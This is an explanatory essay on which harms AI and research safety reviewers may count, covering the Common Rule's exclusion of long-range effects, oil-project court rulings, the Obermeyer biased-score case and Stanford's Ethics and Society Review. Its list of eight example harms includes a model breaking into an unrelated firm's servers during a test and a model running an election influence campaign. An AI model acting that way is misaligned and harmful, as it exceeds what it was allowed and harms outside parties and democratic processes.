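# Which harms a safety reviewer may count when assessing an AI system

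## What it means to limit the harms a reviewer may count

A safety reviewer is a person or body that assesses a study, model or product for harm and can approve, block, change or report on it. Four kinds of body do most of the safety reviews of AI: ethics boards at universities and hospitals, internal committees at AI companies that decide whether a new model is ready for release, government regulators and testing institutes, and outside evaluators who test models built by others.

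Reviewers' powers differ a good deal. An institutional review board (IRB) is the committee that must approve research on human subjects under US federal rules. If it refuses a study, the institution's own officials cannot then approve it under the US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (HHS, 2018). An outside evaluator of AI models usually has no such veto. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the end of 2025, companies took part in audits voluntarily and most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Companies that granted more access could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper adds that release deadlines can push safety teams inside companies to narrow what they examine.

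Every reviewer has a remit, which is the set of harms it may or must weigh. A harm inside the remit is in scope. A statute, a contract, ministers or a company's safety framework (its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for) can set the remit, and sometimes it is little more than habit. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests models, the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". If a tester there found that a model was biased, the problem would be real but largely outside the institute's remit.

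### Unlikely, acceptable, out of scope

People often confuse three different reasons for letting a system go ahead, all of which lead to the same visible decision. Suppose a hospital committee reviews a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines. The committee may judge a fatal overdose unlikely, because testers asked the chatbot thousands of questions and never got a lethal answer. It may expect some wrong answers and accept them, because the nurses on the telephone line that the chatbot replaces give more. And it may have no authority to consider that the hospital will then dismiss those nurses.

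The committee would reconsider its judgment about likelihood if a later test produced a lethal answer, and its judgment about acceptability if a better telephone line became available. But no amount of evidence about the nurses would change its assessment until someone rewrote its remit.

Risk management, which engineers and insurers developed for older technologies, separates these judgments into steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the order of the international standards. Planning sets the scope and the criteria before anyone estimates the risks. Identification lists what could go wrong, analysis estimates how likely and how bad each event would be, and evaluation decides whether that much risk is acceptable. Mitigation then reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

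The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a similar loop. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company identifies the risks of its model, estimates their likelihood and severity, and keeps mitigating until every identified risk is acceptable. A harm the company has not identified therefore cannot hold up a release.

Reviewers used to settle many cases by judging a harm unlikely, but they can now do so less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, notes that some developers say their tests no longer rule out a "high" level of risk, for instance in finding and exploiting software flaws. When a reviewer cannot call a harm that is in scope unlikely, they have to decide whether to accept it.

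### Six questions that a remit answers

A remit that looks like a single rule still answers six questions, though its drafters may have thought about only two or three of them.

1. Who is harmed? A rule can protect the patient in a drug trial and leave out the patient's partner, who is a third party, meaning someone who is neither a user of the system nor a subject of the study.
2. How many decisions lie between the system and the harm? A model that deletes a firm's files does direct harm, because nobody else decides anything in between, while a model whose forecast persuades a bank to close branches does downstream harm, which happens only after other people act on what the system produced.
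3. How soon does the harm come? A reviewer may count a poisoning next week and leave out the skills that doctors lose over ten years of relying on software.
4. How severe is it, and how concentrated? A severity threshold of a hundred deaths leaves out an accident that kills ten, and a rule about single events leaves out diffuse harm, which spreads thinly over many people or a long time.
5. Compared with what? If any library holds the instructions that a chatbot gives out, a reviewer who counts only marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what existing tools or rival systems already make possible, will count almost nothing.
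6. At what stage? A reviewer who sees only the finished product has no say over what the model did in training, in testing, or while the company's own staff were using it.

Courts have argued for decades, mostly in environmental law, over the number of decisions between an action and a harm, and two supreme courts gave opposite answers about oil within a year of each other. In the British case, Surrey County Council had assessed a plan to pump oil from six wells over 20 years, but had counted only the greenhouse gases that the site itself would release. The UK Supreme Court held by three to two, in *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), that the council also had to assess the gases from burning the oil elsewhere. Both sides agreed that somebody would inevitably burn the oil and that an established method could estimate the emissions. The majority thought steel might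 be different, because it can end up in so many products that no meaningful estimate may be possible. The ruling still allowed the council to approve the wells once it had counted the harm.

The American case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, much of it to refineries on the Gulf Coast. A federal board wrote more than 3,600 pages on the railway's environmental effects. It mentioned the extra drilling and refining that might follow but did not fully analyse them. The US Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition et al. v. Eagle County, Colorado, et al* (2025), held that this review was enough. The court reasoned that other people's separate projects break the causal chain, even where their effects are foreseeable, and also that the board had no authority over wells or refineries.

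The courts disagreed partly because a railway is one step further from the oil than a well, but they also applied different tests. The British majority asked whether the effect was certain and measurable, while the American court put more weight on whose decision it was. A general-purpose model is usually more like steel than oil because it has so many uses, so a lot would depend under the British test on how well anyone can predict its use.

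Limits also vary in strength. The American ruling allows the board to leave the wells out but does not forbid counting them, and the board had in fact forecast how many wells the line might bring. The Common Rule, the US federal policy protecting research subjects, goes further and tells boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A rule can also give a harm less weight without excluding it. For example, in the passages reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), guidance for Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that come about through somebody else's free choice.

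The committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics (SACHRP) found in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that federal rules mostly do not address foreseeable risks to people who are not research subjects, such as the family of someone in a vaccine trial. Many review boards weighed those risks anyway. The committee recommended that all boards do so, but only for risks greater than those of ordinary daily life, and it suggested using probability, magnitude, foreseeability and causal proximity to decide which risks to count. Because probability is one of these criteria, the boundary between "unlikely" and "out of scope" is less clear in practice than the standards suggest.

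The figures on concentration come from securities disclosures rather than safety reviews. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,901 incidents in which AI systems caused harm with what the companies responsible disclosed before and after each one. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, meaning software errors or breaches by attackers, and in 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

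Two November 2024 incidents involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show the split. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings covered that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and no filing covered that. Allmendinger and colleagues' explanation is that when harm falls on everyone, no single person can hold the company to account, so the harm never becomes a financial risk. That seems plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it, because companies have other reasons to write vague filings. The gap does not depend on fine categories, since half of the incidents had no match by type of risk and about a quarter had none even when the disclosure of any AI harm counted as a match.

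Slow harms are harder to measure than sudden ones. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social phenomena such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They leave out what they call structural risks, such as the gradual loss of skills and the transformation of the economy, though they say they do not oppose auditing these. They checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms. The list covered every entry that involved both a frontier system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) and very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the list covers sudden harms but weak evidence about slow ones, because the database records incidents, and a profession's gradual loss of skills does not happen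 on a particular date.

AI developers and older industries use safety cases at different stages of a system's life. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In fields such as nuclear power, engineers maintain one from early development until they retire the system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases deal mainly with the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made sound decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that models a company uses only internally can also do harm.

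### Eight harms to try a remit on

The six questions are easier to use with particular harms in hand. All eight of these involve an AI system:

- A user follows a chatbot's wrong medical advice and dies.
- Over several months, a user comes to depend on a chatbot emotionally.
- A fake sexual image, made with an image generator, shows a woman who has never used the system.
- A model helps a novice to make a pathogen.
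- Patients get less care than they need because a biased score ranks them as less ill than they are.
- Many workers lose their jobs over five years as employers adopt AI.
- During a test, a model breaks into the servers of a firm that has nothing to do with the test.
- A model runs an influence campaign in the weeks before an election.

Few people would deny that these are harms. They disagree about which reviewer, if any, has the job of weighing each one.

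### Why anyone limits a remit

The plainest reason to limit the harms a reviewer may count is that the reviewer may not be competent to judge all of them. A board of medical researchers can judge a drug dose but may know nothing about labour markets. SACHRP notes that institutions already have infection-control and occupational-safety staff to handle some of the risks an ethics board might otherwise take on. It also acknowledges a common worry about "mission creep".

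Speed is another reason to limit which harms count. The US Supreme Court blamed sprawling environmental reviews for "delay upon delay". It also complained that opponents, not all of them motivated by concern for the environment, used the reviews to stop projects that complied with every other law.

Predictability also matters, since a developer wants to know in advance what a reviewer will ask about. The UK Supreme Court judges split over the Surrey oil case, but all agreed that different councils should not be free to give opposite answers on whether such emissions count. The American court let each agency draw its own line within reason, which gives up some predictability for flexibility.

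The last reason is to keep reviewers out of political decisions. Lord Sales, dissenting in the Surrey case, thought that emissions from burning oil were a matter for national government, and that a local planning authority should not make decisions based on its own views about them. A technical body that rules on political questions may also lose the trust it needs to do its technical work.

A narrow remit does little damage if another body covers the harms it leaves out. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, made roughly that argument for the renamed institute in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament. He said that his department dealt with bias and discrimination "in other places", and named a challenge programme that supports work on remedies and a separate effort on AI assurance. Supporting work on remedies is different from testing each new model for bias. If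 no other body does that testing, nobody weighs that harm, however well the institute does its own work.

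## The Common Rule: research boards told to leave out long-range effects

The Common Rule covers research on people that US federal agencies conduct or pay for, apart from some exempt categories. Before a study starts, an institutional review board must find that it meets a list of conditions. Under the condition about risk and benefit, at 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the research risks (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). For example, a board may consider the headache that a spinal tap causes, but should not consider what a legislature might do with the results.

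### What a board weighs

A study meets the condition if the risks to its subjects are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects", and to the importance of the knowledge the board can reasonably expect from the study.

Under the Common Rule, a research board counts only the risks to subjects that the research adds. If a cancer patient would have had chemotherapy anyway, the board doesn't count the nausea it causes, but it does count the risks of an extra biopsy done for the study.

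The rule includes the words "if any" because subjects may get no benefit from a study. A healthy volunteer who takes a new drug so that researchers can find the right dose gets no medical benefit from it. Such a study can go ahead because of the importance of the knowledge it may produce. This brings people other than the subjects into the assessment, since knowledge is important mostly for what it will do for later patients or the next group of researchers.

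The exclusion covers only harms that are "long-range" and come from applying the knowledge gained in the research. The clause does not define "long-range", and its only example is the possible effect of the research on public policy.

In practice, the exclusion depends mainly on how many decisions lie between the study and the harm, rather than on how long the harm takes to appear. If a trial drug gives a subject a tumour 20 years later, the board must weigh that as an ordinary risk to a subject, because nobody had to apply the knowledge gained from the study to cause it. The exclusion is less clear if a police force adopts a new method of lie detection a month after the study of it is published. The police are applying the knowledge, but a month is hardly long-range, and the text does not settle whether a board may count the harm to innocent people who fail the test.

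The condition already concerns only risks "to subjects", and most people whom a later policy hurts were never subjects. The exclusion changes what a board may count when the subjects belong to the group that the findings later hurt. If people on welfare volunteer for a study, and a state uses the results to cut welfare, the volunteers themselves are worse off. Without the exclusion, a board could have counted that as a risk to subjects.

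### How the exclusion got into the rule

The 1974 federal rule did not exclude long-range effects. It required a committee to decide whether the benefit to the subject and the importance of the knowledge to be gained together outweighed the risks to the subject, according to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, which compares successive versions of the rule. That year Congress also created a commission to work out the ethics of research on human subjects and to study how review boards performed.

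The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects is best known for the *Belmont Report*, which set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commissioners wrote that the risks and benefits of research may affect subjects, their families and "society at large", and that effects on the immediate subject will normally "carry special weight". This wording implies that effects on families and society carry some weight too.

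Another passage, though, points towards the later exclusion. The commissioners asked investigators and members of their institutions to think ahead about the benefits and risks of a particular project. They gave "members of the larger society" the duty to recognise the "longer term benefits and risks" of new knowledge from scientific research in general. The exclusion fits this division of labour quite well. Unlike a review board, however, "the larger society" is not a specific group that can meet and vote.

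The exclusion dates back to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Report and Recommendations* (1978) on review boards. In *Institutional Review of Medical Research* (1983), law professor Robert Schwartz pointed out that the commission had put the exclusion in its commentary, not in the recommendation itself. The commission's example, effects on public policy "affecting a segment of the population", was also narrower than today's. The commission said a board could still advise its institution about such effects, even if it could not count them as research risks.

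In 1979 the health department proposed a rule that moved the exclusion into the regulation and widened it. The draft required boards to ignore "possible effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", whether near or distant, and gave no example. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy* (January 1981) restored the word "long-range" and the example of public policy, but not the words "affecting a segment of the population", so the example now covers policy towards anyone. The department's summary of the commission's advice also included the exclusion in the recommended conditions for approval, so a reader of the notice would not have known that it began as commentary.

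The department received more than 500 public comments on the commission's report and the draft rule together, and over a third dealt with the conditions for approving a study. A few commenters found the exclusion unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others agreed that boards should ignore long-range effects. The department replied that it had clarified its intent. It wrote, without giving a reason, that boards should consider only what may result from "the conduct of the research" and not long-range effects on public policy.

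It is odd that the department named nobody to consider long-range effects, because it did say who would take over another task it removed from the same draft. The draft had asked boards to judge whether a study's scientific methods suited its aims, and many commentators replied that boards lacked the expertise. The department withdrew the requirement and explained that peer review already did the job.

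Schwartz thought that disputes over race and IQ led to the exclusion. Researchers were arguing about whether differences in average test scores between racial groups had a genetic cause, and an obvious worry was what governments might do with the answer. This is his inference, and the department's notice neither confirms nor contradicts it. The dropped phrase about "a segment of the population" fits his explanation, but it is modest evidence because it would fit research on prisoners or welfare recipients just as well.

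If the exclusion was meant to keep boards away from such studies, another part of the 1981 regulation already did so for many of them. It exempted research that used educational tests, including cognitive and aptitude tests, as long as nobody could identify the subjects from the records. A comparison of anonymous test scores could probably have gone ahead without any board seeing it, as could many surveys and much observation of public behaviour. Much of the research most likely to influence public policy therefore no longer needed board review. The exclusion matters for the research that boards still reviewed, such as medical trials and some studies that keep identifiable records.

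The regulation did cover people other than research subjects in one provision, which required boards to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others. A board may therefore learn of an injured bystander once a study is running, although the risk-benefit condition did not require it to weigh the risk of that injury beforehand.

The clause omits the commission's remark about advising the institution, but such advice can still matter. The Department of Health and Human Services confirmed that an institution can turn down a study that its board has approved. A dean may therefore refuse a study because of its likely effect on public policy, a ground the board is not supposed to use. But the regulation does not require the dean to look for such effects.

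Later revisions kept the exclusion. The risk-benefit condition stayed essentially the same when other federal agencies joined the policy in 1991. The 2018 revision also kept the sentence, and the only change to it in the 2020 Code of Federal Regulations is that "for example" became "e.g.". The clause remains in the Justice Department's parallel version of the rule in the current eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The Food and Drug Administration's rule, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, has a matching clause, so the same limit applies when a company tests a new drug with its own money.

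### Long-range good counts, long-range harm does not

Schwartz's main criticism is that the rule treats long-range benefits and harms differently. Knowledge is important largely because of its long-range effects, such as the patients it may cure or the accidents it may prevent, and a board counts these benefits. But the board has to leave out any harm the same knowledge may do in the same distant way, through other people's decisions. The rule therefore asks for something like a cost-benefit analysis that omits some of the largest harms.

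His example was fetal viability. At the time, under the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*, American states could ban most abortions once a fetus could survive outside the womb. Suppose researchers wanted to test a ventilator that would keep babies born earlier in pregnancy alive. If it worked, states could also ban abortions earlier, and some women would lose access to abortions that had been lawful. A board could count the babies the ventilator would save in later years but not the harm to these women, because that harm would come through public policy.

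The example also shows that the wording is not neutral between political views, because it excludes long-range effects only "as among those research risks". A board whose members opposed abortion would see the change in the law as a good thing and, on a literal reading, could count it towards the importance of the knowledge, while a board that favoured abortion rights would see it as a harm and have to ignore it. The department probably did not intend this, since in 1981 it told boards to disregard long-range effects on public policy without distinguishing good ones from bad, but it did so in an explanation that is not part of the rule.

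An invented study of a genetic test that predicts early dementia illustrates the mismatch, with every effect measured in years of healthy life. Volunteers lose 2 years in total to complications from the study, and a few gain 1 year between them by starting treatment sooner. Later patients gain 40 years because doctors can use the test to treat them earlier. But insurers also start using the test to turn away people with the gene, and those people lose 60 years in total because they go without care.

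| What the board counts | Good | Harm | Balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the Common Rule allows | 1 + 40 | 2 | +39 | Approve |
| All effects | 1 + 40 | 2 + 60 | −21 | Refuse |
| No long-range effects, good or bad | 1 | 2 | −1 | Refuse |

The same study passes easily under the rule but would fail if long-range harm were also counted. Excluding long-range harm changes the result whenever that harm is greater than 39 years, and not otherwise. For most studies, the exclusion presumably makes no difference.

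No real board has figures like these. The *Belmont Report* warns that quantitative methods will be available "only on rare occasions", and that talk of balancing risks and benefits is a metaphor. The mismatch remains even without figures, because a board that ignores a harm is giving it a value of zero.

The last row of the table suggests why the mismatch is hard to remove. If boards left out long-range benefits as well as long-range risks, a study with no benefit to its subjects would have almost nothing to weigh against even a small risk, and boards would have to refuse much basic medical research.

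The University of Nevada, Reno's *Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits*, part of a manual that cites the federal condition, reverses the exclusion. It instructs investigators and the board not to count the long-range effects of applying a single study's findings "as benefits of that study", and it does not repeat the federal exclusion of long-range risks. Taken literally and combined with the federal rule, this would produce the last row of the table. The university plainly does not want that outcome, because the manual lists improved safety and technological advances among the benefits to society and warns boards not to be dismissive of the importance of knowledge. The words "single research study" suggest that the instruction is only meant to stop investigators from claiming that one small trial will end a disease. Alternatively, someone may have misread the federal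 clause.

The rule on informed consent is lopsided in the same way. Since 1981, researchers have had to describe to each volunteer the foreseeable risks "to the subject" and the expected benefits "to the subject or to others", according to the National Academies' comparison of the texts. A consent form for the dementia study would have to mention the benefits to later patients but not the harm to people whom insurers turn away, although some volunteers might well refuse to take part if they knew about it.

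A respectable answer to Schwartz is that the rule exists to protect subjects and was never a cost-benefit analysis. On this view, a board decides whether researchers may fairly invite these people to run this risk, not whether the study would leave the world better off. The 1974 wording supports this view, because the test then was whether the good was enough "to allow the subject to accept these risks". Long-range harm to strangers may be serious, but it falls outside that test because the subject does not bear it.

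Whether a subject's risk is worth taking depends on the value of the knowledge gained. A volunteer in the dementia study accepts a spinal tap to help future patients. If the findings will do more harm than good, the volunteer has taken a risk for nothing, so even a board that cares only about subjects has a reason to object.

### Arguments for the narrow remit, and the replies

The usual defence of the exclusion is that boards do not know enough to predict long-range effects. In the dementia study, for example, the 60 years of harm would disappear if legislators forbade insurers to use the test. The study would then do more good than harm only if the chance of such a law were above 35%. Nobody has drafted one, yet a board made up largely of doctors would have to judge whether the chance was 30% or 40%.

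But the board already makes forecasts of this kind when it judges the importance of the knowledge. The 40 years of benefit depend on whether doctors adopt the test, whether early treatment works and who pays for it. If a board can guess at those, it can also guess at what insurers will do. The Nevada manual also provides for consultants with additional expertise. A board's lack of expertise is a good reason to be cautious in estimating both benefits and harms, but a weaker reason to count only the benefits.

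The worry that boards would become partisan is harder to answer. When Elisa Hurley was executive director of PRIM&R, an association for people who oversee research ethics, she wrote a blog post questioning the exclusion, and an unnamed reader replied with an example. A discussion at one of the association's meetings had convinced this reader that some board staff would consider a study harmful if it could support the case for gun control. Many other people would think the same study could save lives. The reader saw great potential for conflict "without any clear basis for resolution", but still thought boards could not ignore the question. This is one person's recollection, but it is plausible.

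The voting rules make partisanship more dangerous because they let a few members block a study. Under the 1981 regulation, a board can meet with a majority of its members, and a majority of those present must approve a study. If only five members of a nine-person board attend, three can block the research. The institution cannot overrule them, although it may set up an appeal to another board. Boards with this much power and so little supervision are poorly suited to settling arguments about guns or abortion.

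Defenders of the rule also fear that boards would block unpopular findings. A board decides before the study, when nobody knows the result. If it refused a study of race and IQ for fear of the answer, it might suppress a finding of no genetic cause, which its own members would have welcomed. Hurley traces the traditional position to academic freedom, under which researchers choose their own questions and everyone relies on peer review to stop bad science.

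She replies that taxpayers fund much of this research expecting it to serve the public good, so it is reasonable to ask scientists to think about how others will use it. She mentions the gunman who murdered ten Black people at a grocery store in Buffalo and appealed to genetics research to justify his racism. Peer review is little protection against such misuse, because it tests whether a finding is sound, and people can misuse sound findings. But the shooting is a weak argument for giving boards a veto, because a board that stopped every study a racist might cite would stop a large part of human genetics. It is a better argument for making researchers explain in writing, in advance, how others might misread their results.

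Fleischman, Levine, Eckenwiler and colleagues (2011) observed in *Dealing With the Long-Term Social Implications of Research* that boards often consider social implications despite the exclusion, and sometimes delay or prevent studies as a result. This weakens the defence that the rule protects unpopular research. The rule may even make matters worse, since a board that objects to a study on excluded grounds can present the objection as something else, such as a worry about the consent form.

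Fleischman and colleagues proposed that an independent, transparent, standing national committee, rather than the boards, advise on research with sensitive social implications. This would address the boards' lack of expertise and the risk of two universities giving opposite answers about the same study. However, the committee would probably review only a few famous controversies, and a study like the dementia test might never reach it.

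The reader who raised gun control proposed a different solution that needs no new committee and no change to the rule's text. The exclusion keeps long-range effects out of the risks, but a board must still judge the importance of the knowledge, and the reader argued that this importance can be negative. Many board members would already hesitate to approve a study so badly designed that it would probably mislead people. The reader suggested that if people would foreseeably go to prison or lose benefits as a result of a study, a board should count that against the importance of the knowledge too.

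The words could be read to let boards subtract long-range harm from the value of the knowledge, but then the exclusion would have no effect. Let R be the risk to subjects, B the benefit to them, K the value of the knowledge and D the long-range harm. A board that counts everything approves a study when R + D is no greater than B + K. Under this reading, a board approves it when R is no greater than B + (K − D), which is the same condition. The department seems unlikely to have excluded a harm from the risks so that boards could subtract it from the benefits, and the 1981 explanation is evidence against this reading, at least for effects on public policy.

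A milder version would let long-range harm reduce the importance of knowledge to zero but no lower. Such harm could then cancel the value of the findings but not outweigh a direct benefit to the subjects. The dementia study would still fail, with a benefit of 1 against a risk of 2. If its volunteers gained 5 years instead of 1, it would pass, although the total with all effects counted would still be −17. This version at least suits a body whose job is to protect subjects, because harmful knowledge could not justify putting anyone at risk, and a trial that is good for its own patients would go ahead.

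Hurley left open whether regulators should delete the exclusion or whether separate bodies should review the social effects of research, as Stanford University had begun to do for AI projects. She noted that the National Institutes of Health already oversees "dual use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that others could easily use to cause harm. So the federal government accepts review of downstream harm in at least one field, outside the boards' ordinary work. A separate body could ask for changes or a written answer without having a board's power to veto research. Those milder powers suit harms that reviewers are likely to disagree about.

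## AI research before ethics boards, and Stanford's second review

The exclusion of long-range effects matters only if a board reviews the study, and much AI research never reaches a board. Hurley (2022), in *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, gave three reasons: companies own much of the data, much of the rest is public or has had names removed, and the worst harm tends to fall on people outside the research, when somebody uses the finished tool on them.

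### How a study avoids review

If a company spends its own money training a model on a million patient records to predict who will become seriously ill, the Common Rule usually does not apply. Doerr and Meeder (2022) note in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm* that many research institutions apply the rule to all their research on people, whoever pays, and that states such as Maryland and New York require it. This probably extends the rule to more university research than commercial software.

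If a university does the same work with a federal grant, someone has to decide whether the study has human subjects. A human subject is a living person whom researchers interact with to gather information about them, or whose identifiable private information researchers use. Once names are removed from the records, the study may have no human subjects, and so nothing for a board to review.

Some boards turn studies away even earlier. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that boards such as Stanford's do not regard a study as research about people if its topic is an algorithm. SACHRP took a different view in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). Discussing photographs of faces scraped from websites, the committee thought the rule was never meant to make boards ask whether each item of data was really "about" the person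 it came from.

Studies that do use identifiable records are often exempt. The exemption for reusing data covers public material such as social media posts, records kept so that nobody can readily tell whose they are, and health data that a separate privacy law protects. SACHRP pointed out that these exemptions date from before AI research was common. It concluded that much of this research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting the people in the data.

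The committee thought that any remaining study would probably count as minimal risk, because collecting and using data is now part of everyday life. A board can then use a faster procedure and will very likely waive consent. The committee expected that most boards, even if they did weigh the risks, would read the exclusion of long-range effects as barring them from considering whether a tool will reinforce existing bias.

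Developers can also argue that testing an algorithm needs no review because it does not aim at general knowledge and so is not research. SACHRP accepted this only for an algorithm that nobody will use beyond the original data. The committee compared a tool meant for use on other people to a new diagnostic test and wanted the same degree of oversight.

The label "minimal risk" may understate the risk even to the people whose data is used. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Research Misconduct* (2026) discusses a newspaper report that unauthorised users obtained children's genomic data from a shared repository. The National Institutes of Health requires the scientists it funds to deposit data there without names, and the scientists often collect this data under minimal-risk review.

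### What a board could have counted in the Obermeyer case

The biased score in the list of eight harms comes from a real case. Many American hospitals and insurers use software to pick out patients who would benefit from extra care, such as more contact with nurses. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied one widely used product at a large hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score by predicting the cost of their care.

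Cost was a poor measure of need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they had worse access to care. The software therefore rated them as less ill than they were. At the score where the hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

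Obermeyer's team then calculated that if equally ill patients had an equal chance of selection, the Black share of the patients flagged would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures are percentages of the flagged group. Doerr and Meeder quote them from the study's summary, where the wording could suggest that 46.5% of all Black patients would get extra help.

If a university team had built this software with federal money and used insurance records without names, an ethics board would probably never have seen it. If the records had identified patients, the board could have counted the risk of a leak and asked how the team would protect the data.

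An ethics board could not have counted the harm to sick Black patients in hospitals that later bought the software, because that harm came only after the hospitals applied what the developers had learned. This would have been true even for patients whose own records were in the training data. The board could still have counted the better care that other patients would get.

A determined board member might have found the problem another way, by asking whether cost is a sensible measure of illness. If it isn't, the knowledge is worth less, and a board may weigh that. But the usual check on such a model would have reassured the board, because the software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer's team compared the scores with a measure of health, and a board has no particular duty to ask for that comparison.

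The researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the system's design so that it predicted a mixture of health and cost, and the measured bias fell by 84%. A reviewer who had raised the question during development could have prevented much of the harm without stopping the project.

### Group harm

Doerr and Meeder call this kind of damage group harm. Removing names from a dataset protects individuals but leaves in the features people share, such as race, illness or neighbourhood, and an analysis produces conclusions about everyone with those features. Someone who never gave any data can then get a wrong diagnosis or lose a benefit. An algorithm may even put people in a group they don't recognise or don't want to belong to.

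They argue that studies of large health datasets are much more likely to cause group harm than traditional studies, partly because hospitals build the findings into software that they apply widely. They expect that a board would rarely be right to refuse such a study. They also worry that boards might become paternalistic toward groups whose members have not asked for protection.

According to Doerr and Meeder, research-ethics professionals disagree about what the exclusion requires. Some treat it as absolute, while others think "should not" is weaker than "cannot" and leaves a board some choice. Doerr and Meeder base this on their own experience and conversations. They say little is known about what boards do in practice and recommend a survey.

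In separate advice on people who are not research subjects, SACHRP said boards should count harms that come directly from a study's conduct or from the publication of its results, and leave out those that depend on a chain of later events. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. A board may count the stigma that the findings bring on such families, but not the possibility that the authorities will put them under surveillance as a result, which the committee considered speculative.

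The line is blurred because stigma also depends on what other people do with a finding. Neighbours have to hear about the study and think worse of the family. The harm in the Obermeyer case would probably be too remote under the committee's test, since a hospital has to buy the software and use it to choose patients. Yet that harm was easier to foresee and measure than many kinds of stigma.

The advice also has a gap, which the committee admitted. The committee asked boards to protect people outside a study, but a study that uses only data without names may have no board. SACHRP assigned the responsibility there to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors together, and none of them has to act if the others don't.

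Seven months later, the committee's advice on AI was more definite. It asked the health secretary to create ways for affected groups to take part in discussing their interests. It then wanted formal guidance so that the department would consider benefits and harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. A funder can consider these effects whether or not a study has human subjects. SACHRP preferred federal action because it feared that letting each institution set its own standard would protect some communities better than others.

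In *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* (2025), Chapman, Quinn, Natri and colleagues would instead widen the boards' work. They ask whether the Common Rule needs revision on how boards weigh risks and benefits, what participants learn before they consent, and when researchers may skip consent. They think boards should consider group harm systematically and that participants should be told about it. The article drew 15 commentaries and an editorial. The reply is titled *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), a concession that clear solutions are hard to find.

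Stanford's reviewers are among those who disagree with the proposal. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) share the concern about groups but argue that boards are overburdened, poorly trained and badly placed to predict downstream effects. They also doubt that consent can help. A woman who refuses to give her DNA to a study because of what it may imply about her ethnic group gains little if others in the group consent, since the findings will apply to her anyway.

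That is a good objection to relying on consent for protection, but a weaker one to telling volunteers about the risk. A person may reasonably not want to contribute to something that could hurt her group, even if her refusal won't prevent the harm.

### Stanford makes the review a condition of funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with AI grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, traces the idea to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about a failed grant application. He recalls in Stanford University's *Q&A* that she said research boards looked at risks to human subjects but not to human society.

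The review is tied to grant funding because nearly every researcher needs a grant, while many AI projects need no approval from a research board. Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal. The institute first judges scientific merit and sends the proposals it would like to fund to a faculty panel. It releases the money only after the researchers complete the panel's process. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

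Panel members have come from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy, history and sociology. At least two of them read each proposal, one who knows its general field and one with a different background. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and send written comments. If the reviewers are worried, the researchers must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or gives up.

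The statement has to cover harm to the society the research is aimed at, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. Applicants must also state what principles researchers in the field should follow to reduce those harms, and how this project will apply them. They must think about what happens when a company they do not control copies the work. A research board should leave out these downstream harms, but the panel considers them alongside the possible benefits to society, including distant ones.

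In early rounds, applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers added the requirement to propose a remedy because they wanted researchers to reduce the harm. This partly removes the easiest way to dismiss an in-scope harm, which is to call it unlikely.

Bernstein and colleagues describe three projects that show how much this achieves. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The researchers cited evidence that teaching is among the jobs least at risk from AI, and promised to design the system for use with a teacher in the room. The panel accepted this. However, the promise covers only the research, so it would not stop a school district from using a later version without a teacher.

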